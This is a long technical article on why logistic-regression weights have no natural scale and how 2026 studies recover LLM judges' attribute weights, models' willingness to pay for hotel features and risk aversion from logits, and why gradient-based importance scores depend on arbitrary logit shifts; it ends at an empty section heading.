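where w₂ is the omitted feature's weight and 3.29 is the variance of standard logistic noise. In Mood's simulations, the true weight was 1 and the omitted feature had a variance of 1. When the omitted feature's weight was 0.5, 1 or 2, the average estimate was 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61. The formula predicts 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so it understates the shrinkage somewhat. For our judge, it predicts 1.34 rather than 1.05, because a length difference of exactly 200 words in one direction or the other makes the combined noise far from logistic.

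The shrinkage makes it hard to compare a feature's weight before and after adding other features. In one of Mood's artificial datasets, intelligence and sex both affect entry to university but are unrelated to each other. Adding sex to the regression raises the weight on intelligence from 0.80 to 0.99. In a linear regression, this change would suggest that sex had been masking part of the effect of intelligence, but here it only means there is less unexplained variation. Mood notes that if the omitted features are unrelated to those in the model, the analyst can still tell the direction of each effect and which feature in the model has the largest effect.

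### Hidden scores and observed choices

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that these worries are usually misplaced. They agree that the problem is real and difficult if the analyst wants to know about a hidden continuous score. They compare it to measuring one group in inches and the other in centimetres, then treating the numbers as if they had the same unit. But if the analyst wants to know about the observed outcome, the problem disappears, because promotion means the same thing for men and women.

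In one of their examples, a randomised treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in one group and from 50% to 80% in another. The treatment has a larger effect on success in the first group, whatever the hidden scores are. They also looked at 84 articles that had a binary outcome and cited Mood's paper. None explicitly distinguished the observed outcome from a hidden one. Most studied outcomes such as death, marriage or home ownership, and one could argue that an underlying continuous variable was of interest in only 17% of the articles.

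They give a similar answer to the problem of omitted features. In another of their examples, a treatment doubles the odds of success among men and among women, but multiplies the odds for the whole group by only 1.86. They regard both numbers as correct, for different groups. By the same reasoning, our judge's weight of 2 describes pairs with a given length difference, and 1.05 describes the whole mixture of pairs.

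Their argument works well for someone who needs a judge to filter out wrong answers, because the first judge is better at this whether the second has smaller weights or more noise. It works less well for someone who wants to know whether two judges apply different standards. If the second judge is the first one sampled at temperature 2, its fitted weights are half as large, but its standards are the same.

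The hidden score is also less hypothetical for a language model than for a promotion committee, because an analyst with access to the logits can check that correctness adds 2 to s at either temperature. But the size of a weight still has no meaning independent of the settings. Suppose the second judge is a separate model whose logits really are half as far apart. Sampling it at temperature 0.5 would double s and reproduce the first judge exactly. If two judges have proportional weights, a user who controls the temperature can turn either one into the other, so the size of the weights describes a model together with its temperature. Changing the temperature can't change the ratios between a judge's weights or remove noise that comes from unmeasured features.

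Choosing the observed outcome as the target still leaves open which scale to measure the effect on. In the example where the treatment doubles the odds for both sexes, the effect is equal on the odds scale, but the treatment raises men's success rate by 17 percentage points and women's by 13. Bloome and Ang (2022) point out in *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?* that the group with the larger effect on one scale can even have the smaller effect on another. They found that about a third of the articles published in the journal *Demography* in 2018–2019 used models in which this can happen.

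### Ratios and anchor features

If the noise divides all of a model's weights by the same number, the analyst can compare the ratios of weights within each model. In Allison's data, professors in more prestigious departments were less likely to be promoted in a given year. One more point of prestige offsets the benefit of about 6 articles for men and 11 for women. Unequal noise between the two models cannot explain this difference, because the noise cancels out of each ratio. Sampling error might explain it, since the weights for women are imprecise.

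Ratios of weights would correctly show that our two judges make the same trade-offs. But they would not show that one judge picks the correct answer 88% of the time and the other 73%, and they would miss any change that scales all the weights by the same proportion, such as the 26% reduction for women.

An anchor feature, such as cost in the earlier transport example, gives the ratios a common unit. The analyst can divide each weight by the anchor's weight after fitting the model, or can build the division into the formula, which researchers call working in willingness-to-pay space when the anchor is price. With length as the anchor, the two judges' indices are

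first judge: 1 × (length + 2 × correctness + 0.5 × formatting)

second judge: 0.5 × (length + 2 × correctness + 0.5 × formatting)

The brackets are identical and give each effect in hundreds of words. The number in front contains the whole difference between the judges.

Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, complains that researchers often treat the two forms as rival models. If everyone in the data has the same weights, both forms give the same fit, willingness to pay and standard errors. Any feature can be the anchor if its weight is clearly different from zero.

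The comparison also assumes that the anchor matters equally in both models. Suppose a third judge has weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which differ from the first judge's only in that length has half the weight. Because length is the unit of measurement, the values of both other features double, and correctness now seems to be worth 400 words rather than 200. The same problem arises when the unit is money. In one of Hess's examples, cost matters less to people with higher incomes, so they will pay more to save time even though time matters no more to them.

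If the anchor's effect is nonlinear, the exchange rate changes with the anchor's value. Hess gives the example of a traveller who responds to the logarithm of cost and currently pays 10. At that price, a small saving in travel time is worth 0.2 per minute, but the traveller would pay about 8.2 more to save 30 minutes, rather than the 6 that this rate implies. An analyst who reports such a rate should state the price at which it applies.

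When weights vary between people, the choice of form can matter because it changes what the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes that people's sensitivity to cost is unrelated to how much they would pay to save time, then people who mind cost more must also mind delays more. If the analyst instead assumes that the raw weights on cost and time are unrelated, then people who mind cost more will pay less to save time. Hess attributes the reported differences in fit to such assumptions.

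Anchored values should be stable when only the temperature changes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found broadly similar willingness to pay at temperatures 0 and 0.7, although the spread across runs depended heavily on the model.

### Average effects on the probability scale

The analyst can also report how much a feature changes the probability of a choice, averaged over the data. A common version is the average marginal effect, which is the average gradient of the fitted logistic curve.

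Leaving out an unrelated feature barely affects this average. In one of Mood's artificial datasets, it reduced a weight from 1.005 to 0.626, but the average marginal effect only moved from 0.142 to 0.143. The smaller weight comes with predictions closer to 50%, where the curve is steepest, so the two changes almost cancel. The first judge shows a similar pattern on pairs that differ by 200 words. Correctness adds 10 percentage points when the first answer is longer (from 88% to 98%) and 38 when it is shorter (from 12% to 50%), an average of 24. An analyst who ignores length sees a rise from 50% to 74%, also 24 points.

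Mood found that ordinary linear regression gave almost the same average effects as logistic regression across several settings, each simulated 1,000 times. An analyst who needs only the average effect may not need a logistic model.

This protection applies only to effects averaged over the data. When Mood instead evaluated the marginal effect at a single point, the average values of the features, adding the missing feature raised it from 0.157 to 0.251 in one dataset and lowered it from 0.076 to 0.044 in another.

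Averages also depend on which inputs the analyst uses. Here is the effect of correctness on the probability of picking the first answer, for different length gaps:

| Length of first answer | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the second | 50% to 88% (+38 points) | 50% to 73% (+23 points) |
| 300 words shorter | 5% to 27% (+22 points) | 18% to 38% (+20 points) |
| 500 words shorter | 0.7% to 4.7% (+4 points) | 8% to 18% (+11 points) |

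In the last row, correctness affects the second judge's choice more. The first judge puts twice as much weight on correctness, but also twice as much on length, and a gap of 500 words almost determines its choice. A dataset full of such pairs would reverse the comparison between the judges.

Long and Mustillo (2018) make the same point about groups of people. They explain that obesity could have the same effect on the probability of diabetes for white and nonwhite people at one age and marital status, but different effects at another. Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, warn that an average can mislead if it includes people outside the population the question is about. Anyone comparing two judges should therefore test them on the same pairs, and choose pairs that resemble those they will be used on.

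Williams's handout compares the biochemists' predicted probabilities of promotion directly, as Long suggested. In a simple model with only sex and articles, a man with 20 articles has a 34% chance of promotion in a given year, and a woman with 20 has a 17% chance. With no articles, the chances are 6% for a man and 8% for a woman. The gap shrinks but does not vanish as the model includes more features. These probabilities don't depend on any assumption about σ, so they are good evidence of unequal outcomes, but they don't show whether committees gave women less credit for their articles.

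### Estimating the noise separately

Some analysts try to estimate the noise. A heterogeneous choice model has one equation for the index s and another for σ, which can depend on features such as sex or age. Allison's correction is a special case in which σ depends only on group membership.

With a binary outcome, the correction works only if at least one feature has the same true weight in both groups. The ratio of that feature's fitted weights then gives the ratio of the noise scales, so the answer depends on which feature the analyst chooses. The first judge has fitted weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 for correctness, length and formatting, and the third has 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If we assume that correctness has the same true weight for both, the noise is equal and the third judge gives half as much weight to length. If we assume instead that length has the same true weight, the third judge has twice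 the noise and gives twice the weight to both correctness and formatting. Both accounts predict the same choices. Kuha and Mills say that this kind of model only moves the untestable assumption elsewhere.

Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, criticises Allison's procedure because its test for unequal noise assumes that the weights are equal, and whether they are equal is what the analyst wanted to find out. When Williams simulated two groups with identical noise but different weights, the procedure wrongly reported unequal noise in the large majority of cases. The second feature's weight was 1 in one group and 2 in the other, a true difference of 1. When the first feature had the same weight in both groups, the average estimate of this difference was 1.06. As the first feature's weight in the second group grew, the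 estimate shrank and eventually became negative.

The order of the tests also affects the result. In the biochemist data, Allison allowed for unequal noise first and then found no significant difference in article weights. Williams points out that if the analyst adds the difference in article weights first, it is significant and the difference in noise is not.

A simpler explanation for the difference in these data may be that the original model fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. In his handout, Williams adds the square of the number of articles to an ordinary logistic regression, so that each further article can count for less than the one before. The gap between men's and women's article weights then falls from 0.038 to 0.005 and is no longer significant.

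Williams prefers the wider family of heterogeneous choice models, partly because they can use outcomes with more than two ordered categories. Suppose our judges can also declare the first answer "much better" when its noisy score is above 2. On evenly matched pairs, the first judge does this 12% of the time. A second judge with the same weights and twice the noise would do it 27% of the time, while one with half the weights and the same noise would do it 12% of the time. We can therefore use the extra category to distinguish the two explanations, provided that both judges use the same cutoff.

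Letting the noise vary between groups can change the conclusion. Williams analysed American survey answers from 1977 and 1989 on whether working mothers can have equally warm relationships with their children. An ordinary ordered model estimated that strong disagreement fell by 5 percentage points and strong agreement rose by 7. When he let the noise vary by year and sex, the model estimated a fall of 8 points and a rise of about 4, so more of the change came from people moving away from strong disagreement.

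These models are also fragile. Williams reports simulations by Keele and Park in which leaving a relevant feature out of the noise equation produced more bias than ignoring unequal noise altogether. They also found that the standard errors were too small. In their reanalysis of a study of abortion attitudes, only 13 of 22 significant coefficients remained significant under a more reliable method.

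Kuha and Mills recommend measuring the hidden score better, for example with several indicators, at least two of which must work the same way in both groups. With a language model, an analyst can sometimes read the logits directly, but may still need a similar assumption. To compare a model's preferences across prompts, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* assumes that the factor converting differences in utility into differences in logits is the same for every prompt.

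## What have studies of language models' choices recovered?

We invented the judge's weights in our examples. Nobody knows in advance what weights a real language model gives to features, or whether a weighted sum describes its choices, so researchers have to estimate the weights from the model's choices or logits. Several studies from 2026 do this, and they mostly recover ratios.

### Attribute weights for 19 judges

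*JudgeProfile* covers 21 judges, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For every pair, each judge chose which answer was better. In separate queries, it chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as correctness, verbosity and empathy. Each judge got every attribute question twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. An attribute is scored 1 if the judge chose answer A both times, −1 if it chose answer B both times, and 0 otherwise.

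These codes record the judge's own assessment of the answers, so a large weight on correctness means that the judge favours answers it rates as correct, which may not actually be correct.

For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (C = 1) to predict its overall choices from the 87 codes and a constant. They left out the two smallest judges, which picked the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing attributes. For the other 19, the regressions correctly predicted an average of 82% of held-out choices.

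The scale problem affects the raw weights. When all judges use the same attribute codes, the largest positive weight is 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and 0.52 for Gemma-4-31B. DeepSeek's choices are also less predictable (71%, against 84% for Gemma), so its weights may be smaller only because its choices are noisier.

To remove the scale, the researchers divide each judge's weights by their mean absolute value. For our first judge, the mean of 2, 1 and 0.5 is 1.17, so the normalised weights are 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43. Our second judge, whose weights are half as large, has the same normalised weights. However, the normalised weights depend on which attributes are included. If we added a fourth attribute that the first judge ignores, the mean would fall to 0.875 and the normalised weight on correctness would rise to 2.29, although the ratios between the weights would stay the same.

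Comparisons within one judge don't need this step. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions (0.52) than to correctness (0.33), while Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. All 19 judges give correctness a positive weight.

### How reproducible the weights are

To see how much the weights depended on chance, the researchers fitted each half of the data separately and correlated the two sets of 87 weights. The correlation r ranged from 0.837 to 0.973, depending on the judge. Because each fit used only half the data, they estimated the reliability of the full-data weights with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which gave 0.911 to 0.986.

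The weights of different judges are much less alike, with a mean correlation of 0.609 over the 171 pairs of judges. Some of this difference could be because the judges read the attributes differently, so the researchers refitted every judge on shared codes, using the 19 judges' majority reading of each attribute in each pair they judged. The mean correlation was then 0.575, and the fits predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before (82.0%, down from 82.2%).

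They also simulated all 19 judges having the same priorities by giving each one the average of the fitted weights. They generated choices from each judge's own attribute codes, refitted the weights, and repeated this 20 times. The mean correlation between judges was 0.944, which is below 1 because of estimation error and the different codes. The observed correlation was 0.609, or 0.645 times as large, so those two causes can't explain most of the disagreement.

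A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of each judge's weights, which is useful here, but it also doesn't change when a constant is added to every weight. Weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 correlate perfectly with weights of 3, 2 and 1.5, even though their ratios are 4 : 2 : 1 and 6 : 4 : 3. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that two judges make the same trade-offs.

Judges with quite different weights can also make similar choices. When the researchers replaced each judge's attribute weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the fits still predicted 79.9% of choices, down from 82.2%. So a weight correlation of around 0.6 may make the judges seem more different than they are in practice.

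The high reliability was also measured on the pooled data. When the researchers fitted the weights within single datasets, split-half reliability was 0.78 for MT-Bench but only 0.19 for IF-RewardBench, whose 807 pairs are very little data for estimating 87 weights.

### Why reproducible weights can still be wrong

Split-half reliability measures sampling error, so it doesn't detect the error that correlated attributes cause. In the earlier example, the length and formatting differences our judge sees are always equal, so its choices determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.5. An L2 penalty then selects the split with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.75 and 0.75. Both halves of the data would give roughly this answer, so the reliability would be close to 1, even though the true weights are 1 and 0.5. A judge with the opposite priorities, with weights of 0.5 and 1, would get the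 same estimates.

The simulation with common weights can't detect this. It starts from weights estimated by the penalised fit and measures how well the same procedure reproduces them, so it doesn't test whether the starting weights were right.

Many of the 87 attributes overlap, including depth, explanatory depth, detail level, elaboration and informativeness. Depth has the smallest average weight, about a quarter of the typical weight, but choosing the deeper answer matches the datasets' reference labels 65% of the time. Some of depth's weight may well have gone to its near-synonyms, though the comparison is only suggestive because the labels are not the judges' own choices.

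The weights also depend on the choice of codes. Correctness has a higher average normalised weight than strategy quality with each judge's own codes (4.29 versus 3.20), but a lower one with the shared codes (3.26 versus 3.88). The weight on harmfulness goes from −5.71 with the judges' own codes to −2.54 with the shared codes. *JudgeProfile* acknowledges that correlated attributes, the penalty and differences in how often judges give a consistent reading all affect the weights.

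It also cautions that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". A weighted sum could predict most of a judge's choices even if the judge weighed attributes differently for different questions or responded to combinations of them. The study's evidence is enough to show that the judges' choices follow different patterns, but it is weaker on what any single attribute contributes, especially if the list includes close substitutes for that attribute.

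### Hotel rooms and the price of a view

When price is one of the features, the analyst can express the importance of the others in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* presents models with pairs of hotel rooms and asks them to choose one for a user. The rooms differ in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranges from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers paired the 480 possible rooms at random to make 240 dilemmas.

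They ran the models at temperature 0, so the randomness in the fitted logit model doesn't come from sampling. It stands for whatever the weighted sum fails to explain about the choices across the 240 dilemmas. The fit gives each attribute a weight, and dividing that weight by the size of the price weight gives the attribute's value in Hong Kong dollars. (The researchers standardise the attributes first, so they also have to convert the weights back to their original units.)

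The table has two figures for each model because the researchers repeated the experiment with the two rooms in the opposite order. The last column comes from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of human guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
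| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Better minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models' choices imply higher values for club access and free cancellation than the guests' choices do, and a lower value for the view. Gemini's values change the least when the order changes.

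In the first order, the money value of club access implied by Gemini's choices is less than half that implied by Llama's, even though Gemini's raw weight on club access is about five times as large (9.94 versus 1.94). The money value is lower because Gemini's price weight is 11 times Llama's. Gemini's weights are all larger because a weighted sum describes its choices better than it describes Llama's.

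Dividing the model's constant by the price weight in the same way gives a monetary value for the advantage of being the first option. For Gemini, this is about HK$100 to HK$150. For Llama, it is about HK$660 to HK$960, depending on the run, which is more than the value of a harbour view.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects some of these values. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts in three ways, Gemini's estimates changed little, GPT-4o's changed more and Llama's changed most, with some values for the view, club access and smartphone falling below zero. When they removed a clause saying that the club offers breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by almost half on average for every model. Part of that fall is reasonable, since a club with breakfast is worth more than one with no stated benefits. Adding praise of the harbour's boats and sunsets almost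 doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models, which is harder to justify.

### When the price weight fails

Stating a feature's value in money makes sense only if the model treats price as a cost. The researchers also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Haiku, but excluded all four. The logit fits explained little of these models' choices, the models often picked the first room whatever it offered, and price sometimes had a positive weight.

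A positive price weight means that, other things equal, the model is more likely to choose the more expensive room. Suppose the weight on club access is 2 and the weight on price is 0.5 per HK$1,000. The usual formula then values club access at −HK$4,000, which wrongly implies that club access makes the model less likely to choose a room. Raising the price also makes the model more likely to choose the room, so no extra charge could offset the effect of club access, and there is no exchange rate to estimate.

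The three remaining models can fail in the same way. When the researchers told Gemini that a company was paying for a business trip and gave it three examples of a user choosing the more expensive room, its price weight became positive. With the business description alone, the price weight kept its usual sign, but the estimated value of club access was HK$92,562. This estimate mainly reflects how little price mattered. Prices in the experiment never differed by more than HK$1,600, so even the largest price difference counted for less than 2% as much as club access.

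When the prompt instead described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. Price alone separates these choices perfectly, so the logit model has no finite estimate.

Leaving out models with such problems is sensible if the aim is to report prices, but it also means the study's orderly results come from models chosen partly because their results were orderly. For someone deciding whether to let a small model make bookings, its position bias is probably the most important finding.

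### Reading risk aversion from logits

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asks 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios and reply with a single letter. Each portfolio has an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. Seven of the models have published weights, so the researchers could read their logits directly.

Sampling from a language model amounts to adding noise to its logits and picking the token with the largest total. Economists' random-utility theory describes human choices in the same way, with utilities in place of logits. Economists have to infer the utilities from people's choices, but these researchers could observe the logits.

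A logit still isn't a utility in any natural unit. The study assumes that, apart from an amount common to all options,

logit = κ × (expected return − β × R)

where R is the standard deviation squared plus the expected return squared. The number β measures risk aversion, and κ converts utility into logits. A regression of the logit gap between two portfolios on their differences in return and R gives slopes of κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives β, so κ cancels. If the researchers see only sampled choices, both slopes are also divided by the temperature, and that cancels too.

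For example, one portfolio within the study's range might return 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, so R is 136. Another might return 12% with a standard deviation of 40%, so R is 1,744. The riskier portfolio is better if β is below 6/1,608, or about 0.0037. GPT-4o's estimated β is 0.007, so it should prefer the safer one. Qwen 3 (14B), with a β of 0.003, should prefer the riskier one.

The strength of these preferences depends on κ. With an estimated κ of 0.38, GPT-4o's logit gap would be 2.0, and at temperature 1 it would choose the safer portfolio 88% of the time.

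Every model's estimated β is positive, and the largest is less than four times the smallest. The estimates of κ vary much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B). An extra percentage point of return therefore moves Gemma's logits 38 times as far as Llama's.

The value of β depends on the assumed form of the utility function. This form fits the seven sets of logits well (R² between 0.89 and 0.98), but it fits some closed models less closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.43 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and report that its choices closely matched them.

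### Consistency scores that depend on scale

The same study tests whether the models choose consistently. All 12 preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But the test averages out the effect of position, so a model could pass it and still favour whichever option came first. When both options were the same portfolio, most models put nearly all the probability on one option's letter.

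The researchers also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This shouldn't change the odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second, but in every model it did. Their score for this test is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the change in log-odds grows. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored best, at 0.92, and Gemma 4 scored worst, at 0.12.

Gemma, which scored 0.12, also has the largest κ, and Llama, which scored 0.92, has the smallest. This is probably no coincidence, because the score uses log-odds, so the same change in utility gives a model with a larger κ a worse score. Gemma's score corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, and Llama's to a shift of about 0.16. Dividing by κ converts these shifts to roughly 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. Measured in return, the irrelevant option therefore appears to distract Llama more, which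 reverses the ranking, though the conversion is rough because each score is an average.

### Temperature and context

In theory, temperature changes only the scale, so it should be the least troublesome of these settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compares its effect with that of deployment context, the task a model is doing when it makes a choice. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. They chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and could reason for up to 768 tokens first.

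For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made a statistically significant difference in 8 of 150 comparisons (5%). A test at the 5% level would flag about that many if temperature had no effect. Paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the context did so in 22 of 60 (37%). These percentages don't measure how large the differences were.

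In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, human deaths averted and changes to AI systems. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, sometimes ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a single death in some world regions. It did so for six of seven regions when writing a school essay, two when writing a video script, and none in the other contexts.

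Trhlik and colleagues also computed exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling error alone would make this figure greater than 1, so context may not account for all of it.

These ratios also depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at "no change". If two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2, their ratio is 2, but moving the zero down by 1 makes the utilities 5 and 3 and the ratio 1.67. Outcomes close to zero can produce huge ratios, which may explain why the spread across contexts averages 22-fold at the 90th percentile. The median is therefore a better guide to the spread than the 90th percentile.

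Instructions to a judge can also alter its attribute weights. *JudgeProfile* told four judges to consider the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, then compared each judge's fitted weights with the weights that predict those labels, using a similarity measure that ignores scale. The instruction raised the similarity from 0.60 to 0.74 for Qwen3.5-9B but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.54 for Qwen3.5-4B. Both judges agreed with the labels more often when given the instruction, so a judge's agreement can improve even when its weights move further from those that predict the labels.

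### Temperature across models

Temperature is not a standard unit of randomness, even though there is evidence that it barely affects rankings. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* estimates a number, α, that measures how strongly choices follow expected utility. When α is 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the best option more reliably. Choices determine only the product of α and the difference in expected utility, so the study has to fix the utility scale by convention before α has a definite size.

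If temperature only rescaled the logits of a single-word answer, doubling the temperature would halve α. The study varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and gambling on urns. It found support for an effect on α in only two of the four combinations of model and task. According to the study, values of α can be compared within one design but don't justify any overall ranking of models by rationality.

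Models are also hard to compare at the same temperature because the same setting produces very different amounts of randomness relative to their preferences. At temperature 1, one percentage point of return changes the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 and by 0.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Some models don't offer a temperature setting at all. The hotel study left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because those models don't support a temperature of 0.

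### Ratios, sizes and prompts

The estimates in these studies identify different things, and all of them come with a particular prompt:

| Estimate | What it is | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised attribute weights | Ratios within one judge | The attribute codes, overlapping attributes, instructions to the judge |
| Hotel values in HK$ | Ratios to the price weight | Order, wording, the description of the user |
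| Risk aversion β | A ratio of two slopes | The assumed utility function, possibly the prompt |
| Conversion factor κ | A size in logits | The unit of utility, possibly the prompt |
| Sensitivity α | A size on a fixed utility scale | That scale, sometimes the temperature |
| Country rankings | An order | The deployment context |
| Exchange rates between outcomes | Ratios measured from a chosen zero | That zero, the deployment context |

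Taking a ratio removes a scale shared by all features, but not a prompt's effect on a single feature. Praise for the harbour, for example, raises the value of the view relative to everything else, whatever unit is used. Any claim about a feature's value therefore has to specify the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a value for club access of HK$1,874 under one description of the club and HK$864 under a shorter one, and neither figure is the model's value for club access in general.

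## Can models with identical outputs receive different importance scores?

Yes, models with identical outputs can receive different importance scores. Doubling both a judge's weights and its noise doesn't change its choices or the ratios between its weights. But other changes that preserve every prediction do alter the ratios between importance scores, and sometimes reverse their order. Full access to the model doesn't remove this problem, because some scores depend on facts that the outputs don't determine.

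### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding t to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^t, which cancels in the division. The amount t can be any function of the input, as long as it is the same for every option.

Suppose a classifier with two options has logits 2x₁ and 0, and we add 5x₂ to both:

| | Original model | Altered model |
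|---|---|---|
| First logit | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Second logit | 0 | 5x₂ |
| Difference | 2x₁ | 2x₁ |
| Probability of the first option | 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)) | 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)) |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |

The gradient of the first logit gives x₂ no importance in the original model and 2.5 times the importance of x₁ in the altered one, but x₂ has no effect on the probabilities of either model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, although much of the research on explaining image classifiers uses them.

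This is worse than an unknown scale, which multiplies all the weights by one number, because the added function can have any gradient. A model's probabilities alone are therefore consistent with any gradient for a single logit, so they don't determine even the ranking of the features.

The usual training loss can't distinguish between these versions, because it depends only on the probabilities. A penalty on squared weights would select one version. In this linear example, that version has logits x₁ and −x₁, whose squared weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for the original model and 54 for the altered one. Choosing it is a convention, like fixing the noise scale at 1, and gives the first logit yet another gradient, (1, 0).

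### Scores that the shift leaves alone

The shift cancels out of any difference between two logits. Probabilities depend only on such differences, so they and their gradients are also safe. To see how this works for the logarithm of a probability, write

log p₁ = z₁ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Therefore

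gradient of log p₁ = gradient of z₁ − (p₁ × gradient of z₁ + p₂ × gradient of z₂ + …)

Adding the same function to every logit adds its gradient once to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, once to the average, so the two additions cancel. For the altered model, this gives (2, 5) − p₁(2, 5) − p₂(0, 5) = (2p₂, 0), exactly as for the original. The gradient of p₁ itself is p₁ times this, or (2p₁p₂, 0). *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same invariance for probabilities with any number of classes.

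The shift doesn't change our judge's weights either, because its index s is the difference between the logits for its two labels. In a language model, though, the shift keeps all the probabilities the same only if it is added to every token's logit. Raising only the two labels' logits by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes the judge more likely to reply with one of them.

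With two options, the logit difference, the probability and the log-probability all give the same ratios between features. With three or more, the analyst must also choose which options to compare. Suppose the logits are 2x₁ + x₂, 0 and 2x₁. The first option differs from the second by 2x₁ + x₂, so x₁ matters more to that comparison. It differs from the third by x₂, so only x₂ matters there. The gradient of log p₁ combines the two comparisons and equals (2p₂, p₂ + p₃), so x₁ ranks first when the second option is more probable than the third, and x₂ ranks first when the third is more probable. These rankings disagree even though the shift changes none of them.

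A practical drawback of probabilities is that their gradients can nearly vanish. When the judge is nearly certain, with an s of 10, the gradient of its probability with respect to correctness is only about 0.00009. Lerma and Lucas generally favour scores taken after the softmax, but accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients may work better with logits. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a late layer of an image network, is one such method. When there are only two options, the analyst can avoid both problems by using the difference between their logits.

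### Does this happen in real networks?

Models with identical outputs can certainly be made to receive different importance scores. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this with VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class's logit. This left the class probabilities unchanged, but Grad-CAM heat maps computed from logits now highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Heat maps computed from probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the added connection, because it has no effect on the loss.

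Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training might produce the same problem by accident, but their example is a deliberate alteration. The logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if those gradients can be arbitrary. As a possible explanation, they read a logit as describing how common an input is together with a given class. In that reading, the 5x₂ in both logits would mean that inputs with a high x₂ are more common, without favouring either class.

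To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra term that pushed this implicit description closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and pushing the description away from the real distribution made them less so. On a dataset with 100 classes, the extra term also lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The experiments support their explanation, but they only conjecture that standard training brings the description close to the real distribution by accident. If it does, a neat heat map from a logit may partly show what the model treats as a typical dog, when the user wants to know what made it choose "dog" over "wolf". They therefore advise researchers who test heat maps by deleting pixels to measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit.

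Some evidence also favours logits. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained image classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a planted pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels were responsible. Methods related to integrated gradients generally found the pattern better when applied to logits, while Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with probabilities. The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Logits were therefore usable in the networks tested, which is compatible with the shift argument, but they may not be in a network that someone has altered or trained differently.

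### Re-encoding the inputs

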